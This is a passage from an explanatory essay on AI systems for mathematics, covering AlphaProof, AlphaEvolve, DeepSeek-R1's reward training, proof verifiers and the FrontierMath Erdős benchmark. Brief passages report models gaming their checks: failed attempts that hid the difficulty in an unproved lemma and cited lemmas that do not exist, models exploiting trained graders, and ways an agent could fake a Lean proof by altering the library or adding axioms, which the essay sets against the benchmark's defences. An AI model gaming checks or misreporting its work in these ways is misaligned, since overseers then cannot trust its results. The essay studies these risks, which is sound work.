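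Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that few academic groups could afford the training and that days of test-time RL for one problem are too slow. They note that AlphaProof's successes are mostly in school and undergraduate competitions, and they regard research mathematics as a considerable further step. They leave open how a program might learn to recognize which questions are interesting.

### Provers after AlphaProof

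Other Lean provers soon scored highly in competitions. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5, a language model trained to use Lean as a tool, solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition. AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Language models writing proofs in ordinary prose solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, though Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* judges all five significantly easier than the hardest one AlphaProof solved in 2024.

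Research problems are a harder test because nobody knows in advance whether a proof exists. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system built around a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the basic version, the model edits a Lean file, the compiler returns error messages, and the model tries again. If an attempt ends with gaps in the proof, the model records lessons for the next attempt. The full version adds a shared pool of partial proofs, a cheaper model that ranks them, and AlphaProof as a tool for filling gaps.

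The researchers ran the full version on 353 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and it solved nine. One was Problem 125, open since 1996. Let A be the whole numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 3, and let B be the same for base 4. The problem was whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N becomes. The system proved that they do not. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years.

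AlphaProof Nexus solved 2.5% of the Erdős problems it attempted. Each solution cost a few hundred dollars, excluding the cost of the 344 failures. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* also cites the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that AI succeeds on one or two percent of Erdős problems, mostly the easier ones.

Afterwards Tsoukalas and colleagues ran simpler systems on the nine solved problems. The basic version, which did not use AlphaProof, also solved all nine. It was cheaper on most of them, but the full version cost between a half and a fifth as much on two of the hardest. AlphaProof's tree search on its own solved none. The comparison is biased towards the full version, because the researchers chose the nine problems it had solved and so left out any that only the basic version could solve. AlphaProof also ran without test-time RL,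 which it had needed for every problem it solved at the Olympiad. Even so, within two years a general language model with a Lean compiler had solved problems that the specialised prover's search did not. The basic version also solved nothing when it used smaller language models, so Lean alone was not enough.

Much other work uses Lean to check mathematics that people or machines have already found. Gauss, a system from Math Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the proofs of the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions, which were part of the work that earned Maryna Viazovska a Fields Medal. For 8 dimensions it started from a detailed plan that people had written, and for 24 it worked from the original paper. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised all seven target theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems in about 27,000 lines. Aristotle, a commercial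 Lean agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours. OpenAI has also released manuscripts written by one of its models, together with Lean versions, a collection cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026).

Proof length remains an obstacle. According to *FormaTheoria* (2026), the proof of a substantial theorem may need tens of thousands of lines of Lean, typically more than an agent can reliably complete in one run. Its system records the unfinished parts and alternates between an agent that tries to prove statements and another that breaks difficult statements into smaller ones. Its distant target is the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics.

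### The five questions for formal proof

Lean is an exact simulator of what a tactic does, and AlphaProof's version can save any state and return to it later. Hubert and colleagues had to make Lean faster and more reliable for RL, for instance by limiting how long a tactic could run and how large its numbers could be.

Lean checks almost perfectly whether a proof establishes the statement as written, but it does not check whether that statement is the intended one. In two of the Erdős problems, the word "density" had several possible readings, and Nexus proved the statements under an unintended reading. After a correction, it solved the intended versions too. It also solved a problem from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green, but for real-valued functions, and Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample for the complex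 case, and Nexus proved that it worked.

Lean also does not score partial progress, so Nexus needs a language model to rank unfinished proofs, and that ranking is subjective. The highest-ranked failed attempts often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem, even when the instructions forbade this. Some lemmas described as established results did not exist. Lean did not accept any of these attempts as proofs.

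The rules of inference are fixed, but people can keep adding definitions. Because of gaps in Mathlib's geometry, the researchers did not use AlphaProof on one type of Olympiad problem. They also added about 100 elementary theorems and some tactics of their own. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their successes come mainly from areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where the library is mature and problems often break into manageable parts.

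A supply of training tasks was the hardest condition to meet, because AlphaProof depended on human-written problems and a language model, whereas AlphaZero got its tasks from self-play. Of DeepMind's four systems, AlphaProof relies most on human knowledge, and its results are the furthest from superhuman.

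## AlphaEvolve: a general language model with an automatic evaluator

In May 2025 Google DeepMind returned to AlphaTensor's problem with AlphaEvolve, a system that nobody had trained for that problem. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write and edit computer programs, and an automatic evaluator scores each program. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that, for 14 matrix sizes, it found methods that use fewer multiplications than the best previously known. This is nearly a controlled comparison with AlphaTensor, since the laboratory, the problem and the test of correctness were the same, but the researchers also changed how the search works and which numbers it may use.

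### The loop

A person first writes the evaluator, a function that takes a candidate solution and returns one or more scores. They also supply a starting program, which can be crude, and mark the parts the system may change.

The kissing number problem, for example, asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. On a table, six coins fit around a seventh. The answer in 11 dimensions is unknown. An evaluator can run a candidate program that outputs a list of sphere positions, check that every sphere touches the central one and that no two overlap, and return the number of spheres. Checking 593 spheres for overlap requires comparing about 175,000 pairs, which a computer does almost instantly.

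In each round, AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database and puts it into a prompt with its scores and a few other successful programs. A Gemini model replies with an edit that specifies a passage of code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, the evaluator scores the new program, and the program goes into the database, where later rounds may use it. Selection favours variety as well as high scores, because keeping only the highest scorer would soon fill the database with near-copies. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and complexity as traits that selection can use to keep programs varied.

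Gemini's weights do not change while AlphaEvolve runs, so Gemini is no better at the next problem when the run ends. The score resembles a reward, but AlphaEvolve uses it to improve its collection of programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this approach with methods that adapt a model's weights to the problem. AlphaEvolve is therefore a search guided by what Gemini learned beforehand, largely from human text and code, rather than RL from scratch. Novikov and colleagues suggest training future models on AlphaEvolve's results, and some successors, such as *ThetaEvolve* (2025), already learn while they search.

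Novikov and colleagues also switched off parts of the system one at a time. On the matrix problem, results were clearly worse when the model received the same starting program every time instead of its best earlier attempts. They were also worse with only a small language model or without background information in the prompt. The researchers did not report a test with random edits in place of the model's, which would have isolated the value of its training. The flip-graph searches showed that random changes can make substantial progress on this problem.

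### Matrix multiplication again

AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for schemes, whereas AlphaTensor chose the multiplications in a scheme one at a time. The starting program used a standard method that fixes the number of multiplications, starts with random coefficients, measures the error, and gradually adjusts the coefficients to reduce it. AlphaEvolve changed the adjustment rule, added random noise, and added penalties that pull the coefficients towards whole numbers and halves. The program that found the 48-multiplication scheme for 4 × 4 matrices resulted from 15 successive changes.

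The evaluator ran each program from many random starting points and rounded the coefficients to make the scheme exact. It returned the lowest number of multiplications reached and the share of starting points that reached it. The share can show improvements too small to change the whole-number count. For example, a program that reaches 49 multiplications more often than its parent is probably better at searching.

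| Matrices | Best earlier count | Earlier record from | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 times 4 × 4 | 49 | Strassen | 48 |
| 3 × 4 times 4 × 7 | 66 | numerical methods | 63 |
| 4 × 4 times 4 × 5 | 62 | flip graphs | 61 |
| 4 × 5 times 5 × 5 | 76 | AlphaTensor | 76 |
| 5 × 5 times 5 × 5 | 93 | flip graphs with symmetry | 93 |
| 4 × 4 times 4 × 9 | 104 | numerical methods | 108 |
| 6 × 6 times 6 × 6 | 153 | flip graphs with symmetry | 156 |

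Novikov and colleagues tried 54 sizes in all. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14, matched it for 38 and fell short for two, both large. Beyond 5 × 5, the evolved programs often ran out of memory.

The 4 × 4 result lowers the exponent from Strassen's 2.807 to about 2.792. For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five rounds of the new scheme take about 255 million multiplications, compared with 282 million for Strassen's.

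Some of the advance over AlphaTensor came from the researchers' choices. Their starting program already worked with complex numbers, and their evaluator accepted halves as coefficients. AlphaTensor's game allowed neither, so AlphaTensor's failure to find the scheme is not evidence that RL is the weaker method.

### Priority and generality

The scheme's use of complex numbers limited its usefulness, because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications. Applied directly to matrices of ordinary numbers, the scheme would overtake Strassen's only after more than 50 rounds of subdivision, on matrices far too large for any computer.

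A month later, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed the restriction in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They point out that complex numbers can come from the choice of coordinates alone. For example, rescaling one coordinate in Strassen's scheme by the square root of −1 introduces imaginary numbers throughout a scheme that doesn't need them. They found a change of basis that removes the imaginary numbers from AlphaEvolve's scheme and leaves only fractions. Their version works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2. They did the same for the 63-multiplication scheme for multiplying 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 matrices.

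AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to reach 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues say it was, but Dumas and colleagues note that someone had already announced a similar result. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), Dumas and colleagues add that the earlier scheme cannot be written without complex numbers. So the two schemes must differ by more than a change of basis, and AlphaEvolve's is more general.

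DeepMind's description of the result as the first improvement on Strassen's method in 56 years is also accurate only when excluding arithmetic modulo 2, where AlphaTensor had reached 47 multiplications, and older methods that use fewer than 49. Those older methods do not work when the entries are themselves matrices, so they cannot speed up the multiplication of large matrices.

The 2026 paper also made the scheme more practical. Computers round numbers, and fast multiplication schemes can magnify the rounding errors. The new version was more accurate in tests than earlier fast schemes but needed slightly more arithmetic. People have thus improved the machine's result twice, and the basic discovery made both improvements possible.

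### Open problems in mathematics

Novikov and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems whose goal is to find an object with some extreme property, such as the densest packing of a shape. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved it on about 20%. For many of these problems, AlphaEvolve evolved a series of search programs, each with a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction so far. Early programs tended to make large gains from a random start, and later ones made fine adjustments.

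Most of the improvements are small. In 11 dimensions, the record for the kissing number rose from 592 to 593. Another problem concerns a constant in an inequality used to study sums of whole numbers. Mathematicians knew that the constant lies between 1.28 and 1.5098, and AlphaEvolve's construction lowered the upper limit to 1.5053, closing about 2% of the gap. A construction can move only one of the two limits. For example, an arrangement of 593 spheres proves that the kissing number is at least 593, but ruling out 594 requires a different kind of proof.

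These percentages do not show how AlphaEvolve would do on open problems in general. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to pose them. Gemini's training text also probably included many of the known constructions, so matching a record is weaker evidence than beating one.

Gómez-Serrano and Tao then wrote a follow-up with Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which covers 67 problems. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, including bounds for the Kakeya problem over finite fields.

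In March 2026 DeepMind reported progress on Ramsey numbers. One of these, R(3,13), is the smallest number of guests at which any party must include either three people who all know each other or 13 who are all strangers to each other. A single example of a party of 60 with neither group would prove that R(3,13) is at least 61, and a computer can check whether a proposed example works. Znews' *Google gây sốc*, a Vietnamese news report, says that AlphaEvolve raised the lower bounds of five Ramsey numbers by one each, beating records that were between six and 20 years old.

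### Uses inside Google

| Task | What guided the search | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | a simulator built from past workloads | recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
| Splitting up large matrix multiplications | running time on real chips | 23% faster, and 1% less training time for Gemini |
| An arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | chip area and power use | removed unnecessary bits |
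| Attention, a core calculation in language models | running time, with outputs compared on random inputs | 32% faster |

These figures come from Google, and some are more impressive than others. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that other design tools later found the same simplification of the chip circuit independently. The data-centre result is better supported. The researchers tested the new rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measurements after Google put it into service agreed with the simulator. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had by then been running for over a year.

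Google had also considered a deep RL system for assigning jobs. It chose AlphaEvolve's rule, a formula of a few lines, because the rule performed better and engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. In this one practical task, a language model's edits to a program beat learning from reward, though Novikov and colleagues give no details of the RL system.

### Reproductions with open systems

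DeepMind did not publish AlphaEvolve's code. *GigaEvo* (2025) presents an open-source system built partly to test whether the published results can be reproduced, and notes that DeepMind's description leaves many design choices unspecified. Other open systems include OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) gives the clearest comparison. Its system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems, and it did well with open-weight language models. So the method does not depend on Gemini or anything else private to Google. The results on the other four problems are harder to interpret because the researchers could not run both systems under the same conditions. A weaker model, less computing or an undisclosed design choice could each explain the shortfall. CodeEvolve beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, which the researchers could run with equal budgets,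 on six of nine problems.

The Zarankiewicz paper uses a system based on OpenEvolve to study how many 1s a grid of 0s and 1s can hold without containing a forbidden pattern, and it reports new bounds.

### Problems without an evaluator

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. This requirement excludes work that depends on manual experiments, including much of the natural sciences. A program can propose a drug molecule, but no function can compute its effect on patients. A simulator could replace some experiments, but the search would then find whatever scores well in the simulator.

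Other problems have answers that can be checked but not usefully scored. A proof is right or wrong, so wrong proofs give the search no direction. Language models have since solved some open problems without a problem-specific evaluator, by reasoning in prose or in Lean. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade qualities such as a program's simplicity, but DeepMind did not optimise it for this, and the grade is subjective.

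Even where an evaluator is possible, writing a good one can take most of the effort. Google DeepMind says that most of the mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system, describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led to valid solutions. These accounts are compatible because a problem like the kissing number has an exact definition, while people often discover a requirement of an engineering or scientific problem only when a high-scoring program violates it. Even for the kissing number, an evaluator that tolerated tiny overlaps between spheres would reward false records. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced AlphaEvolve for Google's cloud customers, and Google Cloud asks those customers to supply working code and their own measures of success (*Overview of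 AlphaEvolve*).

### What carried over from the narrow systems

AlphaEvolve runs only finished programs and does not look ahead from half-finished ones, so it does not need a simulator that can return to any state. A single evaluation can use about 100 hours of computing, which is practical because thousands of suggestions from Gemini are usually enough. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system of this kind, needed millions from smaller models. AlphaEvolve's total amount of trial and error is larger than its number of suggestions, though, because many of the evolved programs are themselves search programs that try a great many possibilities each time they run.

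AlphaEvolve kept the narrow systems' automatic verifier almost unchanged, and the verifier's reliability still depends on the task. Verification is exact for matrix multiplication schemes and sphere packings. For the attention code, tests on random inputs guided the search, much as 80 test cases guided AlphaDev on VarInt. Human experts then had to confirm that the final attention code was correct for every input.

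AlphaEvolve's rules are more open than those of any of the earlier systems, because it can write any program the language allows. Its goal is still closed, because the evaluator defines it completely, and people decide things like whether a scheme may use complex numbers.

AlphaEvolve doesn't need a supply of practice problems because it doesn't train a model. A person gives it one problem at a time. Its database plays part of the role of an equally strong opponent in self-play, because the programs it has to improve on get better as the search progresses. But this works only if the evaluator can detect small improvements.

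AlphaEvolve differs from AlphaZero most in its use of human knowledge. The earlier programs learned from millions of games or random cubes, whereas AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini's pretraining, which supplies ideas about optimisation that no one had to build in for the task. It has therefore surpassed the best human results on some exactly scored problems without training on its own attempts. This is evidence in favour of general models wherever people can write an evaluator, but it is unclear how much further such a model would get if its weights were also trained on the scores.

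## Language models that learn mathematics from checked answers

AlphaEvolve never changes its language model's weights, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used automatic checks to do this. It took a pretrained language model and trained it by RL on problems with known answers, without giving it any examples of how to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and R1, a more polished version for ordinary users.

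### What the reward checks

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to predict text. The company skipped the usual next stage, training the model to imitate worked answers, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model's exploration. Each training question came with an instruction to write the reasoning and then the answer, inside separate pairs of markers.

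The reward is the sum of an accuracy score and a format score. The accuracy score depends on the final answer. For a mathematics problem, the model puts its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a simple program compares it with the known answer. For a programming problem, the checker runs the model's code on test cases. The format score depends on whether the reasoning is between the right markers, and neither score depends on the quality of the reasoning.

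Suppose a model is asked for the remainder when 2¹⁰ is divided by 7. It could work out that 2³ = 8 leaves a remainder of 1, so 2⁹ also leaves 1 and 2¹⁰ leaves 2. It could also reason that 10 has two digits, so the remainder must be 2. Both responses get the full reward because the answer is correct. The second method gives the wrong answer to most other questions, so training on a large and varied set of questions still pushes the model towards methods that work. But an argument with a small gap that rarely affects the answer could keep getting the full reward.

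### Learning from a group of attempts

For each question the model writes 16 responses, and the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares them with one another. If response i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose every response has the right format, so that only correctness separates them.

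| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Training then adjusts the weights to increase the average, over the 16 responses, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the adjusted model would write response i, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote it. The ratio starts at 1. Raising it for a correct response, or lowering it for a wrong one, increases the total. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so with ε = 0.2 a correct response stops adding to the total once it has become 20% more likely. This keeps one group of 16 from changing the model too much. Dᵢ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, which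 DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps, and β is a small constant (0.001).

The group's mean plays the same role as the value prediction in AlphaZero, estimating how well the model usually does on this question. There is no tree search. The whole response, including any false starts, gets credit for a right answer.

The model learns nothing from a group of 16 responses if all of them are correct or all are wrong, so it needs questions that are neither too easy nor too hard. About 15% of groups contain at least one correct response when the model solves a question in 1% of attempts, but only about 0.16% do when it solves the question once in 10,000 attempts. R1-Zero could learn because DeepSeek-V3-Base already solved some of the problems, whereas a beginner at TensorGame has no such starting ability.

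### Before and after

DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, and the model wrote about 5.3 million responses in total. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The final score is well above the average human competitor's, but that average is far below the best human result. Every AIME answer is a whole number, so the test checks the final answer, as the training reward did, and does not show whether the model can write a proof.

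During training the responses grew longer, and the model more often checked its work and tried alternatives. At one stage the word "wait" suddenly became common in its reasoning. DeepSeek calls this self-evolution. Nobody wrote examples of such behaviour for this training, but the pretraining text must have included many people correcting themselves, so the reward may have selected a habit the model already had.

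R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Its training had also done little to improve its writing or its answers to general questions, which the reward did not cover. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with several thousand examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style. It also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, and kept this reward even though tests showed that it slightly lowered performance. Later stages added more imitation and used graders trained to predict which answers are helpful and safe. Like AlphaProof, R1 was therefore trained with both imitation and reward, so R1-Zero is the cleaner test of reward alone.

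### Whether the training adds ability

A model that goes from 15.6% to 77.9% has become more useful, but it is less clear whether RL gave it a new ability or only made it use its existing abilities more reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities by giving each model many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k responses is correct.

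A made-up example shows why k matters. Suppose a test has two problems, and the pretrained model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After RL, the model solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the pretrained model averages 11% and the trained one 40%. With 128 attempts, the pretrained model averages about 96% and the trained one averages 50%.

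Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared pretrained Qwen and LLaMA models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that other groups had trained by RL. With one attempt per problem, the RL versions scored higher, in one case by nearly 30 percentage points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the pretrained models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights led by about nine points at 128 attempts. During RL training, scores with one attempt rose while scores with 256 attempts fell. The pretrained models were also already likely to write the kind of reasoning that the RL models produced.

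A model given many attempts at a mathematics problem can reach the right answer by chance, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Among grade-school problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, the pretrained model gave at least one sound argument for 24 of 25, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On the AIME the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but guessing does not explain the result. Guessing is even less likely to explain success on programming problems, where a program has to pass every test.

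This evidence does not establish that RL leaves a model's abilities bounded by its pretraining. A correct proof that appears once in 128 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which one it is, so making it the usual response is a real gain. Given enough attempts, even a randomly initialised AlphaZero would play a perfect game. Yue and colleagues recognise this and argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are realistic numbers, which is fair for short contest problems. Long proofs are harder to reach by repeated attempts because every step must be right. If a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, about one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, about one in three does. The experiments also used fairly small models and did not include R1-Zero.

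*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a direct reply from June 2026, makes the opposite claim for training with a curriculum, meaning a planned order of practice problems. The GRPO table gives a reason to expect that order matters. The update can't reward a solution that never appears, so on a single problem it only makes existing successes more frequent. But practice on easier problems may enable the model to solve a harder one occasionally, and the update can then reinforce those solutions. AlphaProof's test-time RL relies on the same effect. Yue and colleagues' own proposals for better RL include longer training and tasks in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns.

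### Tasks that the model sets itself

DeepSeek removed human demonstrations of reasoning from R1-Zero's training, but the questions and answers still came from outside the model. *Absolute Zero* (2025) removes those as well. One language model both proposes tasks and solves them, and a code interpreter, which runs programs, checks the results.

Each task concerns a short program, its input and its output. For example, a program might double a number and add 3, so that 5 gives 13. A deduction task gives the program and the input and asks for the output. An abduction task gives the program and the output and asks for an input that would produce it. An induction task gives examples, such as 5 → 13, 1 → 5 and 10 → 23, with a short description, and asks for the program. Before a proposed task enters the collection, the interpreter runs its program to confirm that it works, does nothing dangerous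 and gives the same output every time. The model also sees earlier tasks as examples when it writes new ones. It earns more reward for proposing tasks that it then rarely solves, and none for tasks that it never solves.

This method is closer to self-play than anything else researchers have tried with language models in mathematics or reasoning, because the difficulty can rise with the solver's skill. "Zero data" describes only the practice problems, since training starts from a pretrained model and a person chose the three kinds of task. In chess, every self-play game is practice at the skill we want the program to learn. Here the interpreter checks whether an answer is right, but not whether tracing small, odd programs helps with mathematics. The proposer could therefore keep earning its reward with programs that are hard only because they are convoluted.

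### Grading written proofs

A final answer is easy to compare with an answer key, but most mathematics consists of proofs, where the conclusion is given and only the argument needs checking. Lean can check formal proofs, and for proofs in ordinary language, developers can train another language model as a verifier. Experts grade proofs, the verifier learns to predict their grades, and the verifier's grades then serve as the prover's reward. A typical verifier lists the errors it finds in a proof, then gives a score.

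Such a verifier can miss a gap behind a phrase like "it is easy to see", reject a sound proof because the method is unfamiliar, or report errors that don't exist. Missed errors do the most damage in training. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct proof and catches 95% of faulty ones. If 10% of the prover's attempts are correct, about 31% of the accepted proofs are faulty. On harder problems, where only 1% of attempts are correct, about 83% of the accepted proofs are faulty, so most of the reward goes to bad arguments. Training then makes those arguments more common, and the verifier becomes less accurate on the prover's output even though it has not changed.

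DeepSeek did not use trained graders in R1-Zero's reasoning reward because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale RL. For R1, it used them to score general answers for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final RL stage, because it had found that longer use can lead to reward hacking. This risk comes from rewarding a model based on another network's scores, so it should also apply to trained graders of proofs.

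Expert reviewers are more reliable but far slower. First Proof is a set of ten problems from mathematicians' own research, which they had solved but not published. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish correctness without expert review. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a second round with ten new problems, in which the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them, and for seven of the problems, at least one submission passed. The referees could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof, and they also judged novelty and exposition. They would have to repeat this work for every new system, and training just one system, R1-Zero, took millions of judgements.

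### The Olympiad of 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general language model had scored 35 of 42 points at that year's Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Unlike AlphaProof the year before, both models wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the students' time limits. The contest's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs. OpenAI published its model's proofs but had three former medallists mark them, so its score had no official confirmation.

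According to Justin Asher on Lean Zulip (2025), the online forum for Lean users, research groups in formal mathematics were moving away from approaches like AlphaProof's around the same time. They were teaching language models to write Lean code and check each step as they went.

### Open problems

The first claims about research mathematics went badly. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found solutions in published papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, did not know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

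In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best, but the model found an infinite family that does better. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that it did not train specifically for mathematics, and says that outside mathematicians checked the proof. Those mathematicians also wrote a companion paper explaining it. In August the company published ten more results with Lean proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the arguments to the AI system, while people helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean versions.

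Adamczewski and Bloom object that such announcements leave out how many problems a system failed on, what the attempts cost, how much people helped, and whether the ideas were already published. They count the nine Erdős statements that AlphaProof Nexus solved as belonging to seven problems, and consider only four of those unambiguously resolved.

Their alternative is a fixed test, run by Epoch AI. Bloom chose 68 Lean statements from 652 open Erdős problems, picking those he thought most interesting and difficult. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems of this kind before. Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It can use a stored collection of older papers but not the internet.

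An agent that controls its own computer could fake a proof by altering its copy of the library, redefining a word in the statement so that the theorem becomes trivial, or assuming the result as an axiom. The checker, a program called Comparator, therefore runs on a separate system. It requires the statement to be identical to a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel.

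Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the first runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, brought the total to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
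| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this, so no fixed fraction works.

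Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, including failures, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The test probably understates what the models can do, since a model may find an argument but fail to formalise it. The proof about unit distances takes 18 pages of prose but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the prose could cite.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that a newer internal model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the solution took 88 hours, and formalising and checking it took 17. Mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the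 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who advised on AlphaEvolve's problems, says the paper "is not written for humans". Specialists had also been close to a solution. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a disputed loophole.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

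On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model, which it had begun training only on 28 August, according to *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 63% of the 372 as claimed full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. If all the claims hold, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples, the kind of object AlphaEvolve searches for, and most are general proofs.

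*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) lists a manuscript on matrix multiplication, a problem that narrow systems had also worked on. Its result brings the exponent for multiplying very large matrices to 2.25. This is best compared with earlier theoretical work, which had already pushed the exponent below 2.38 with methods that no computer could usefully run, rather than with Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's schemes, whose exponents are far higher. The new method has no known practical use either. However, no evaluator scored partial versions of it, whereas AlphaTensor's designers had to invent a game before their program could work on matrix multiplication at all.

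OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because one contained a wrong sign and the other two depended on that paper, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more, to repair proofs, hypotheses and citations, among other things. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on this scale as normal in frontier mathematics. That seems right for 722 papers, although other mistakes may take longer to find.

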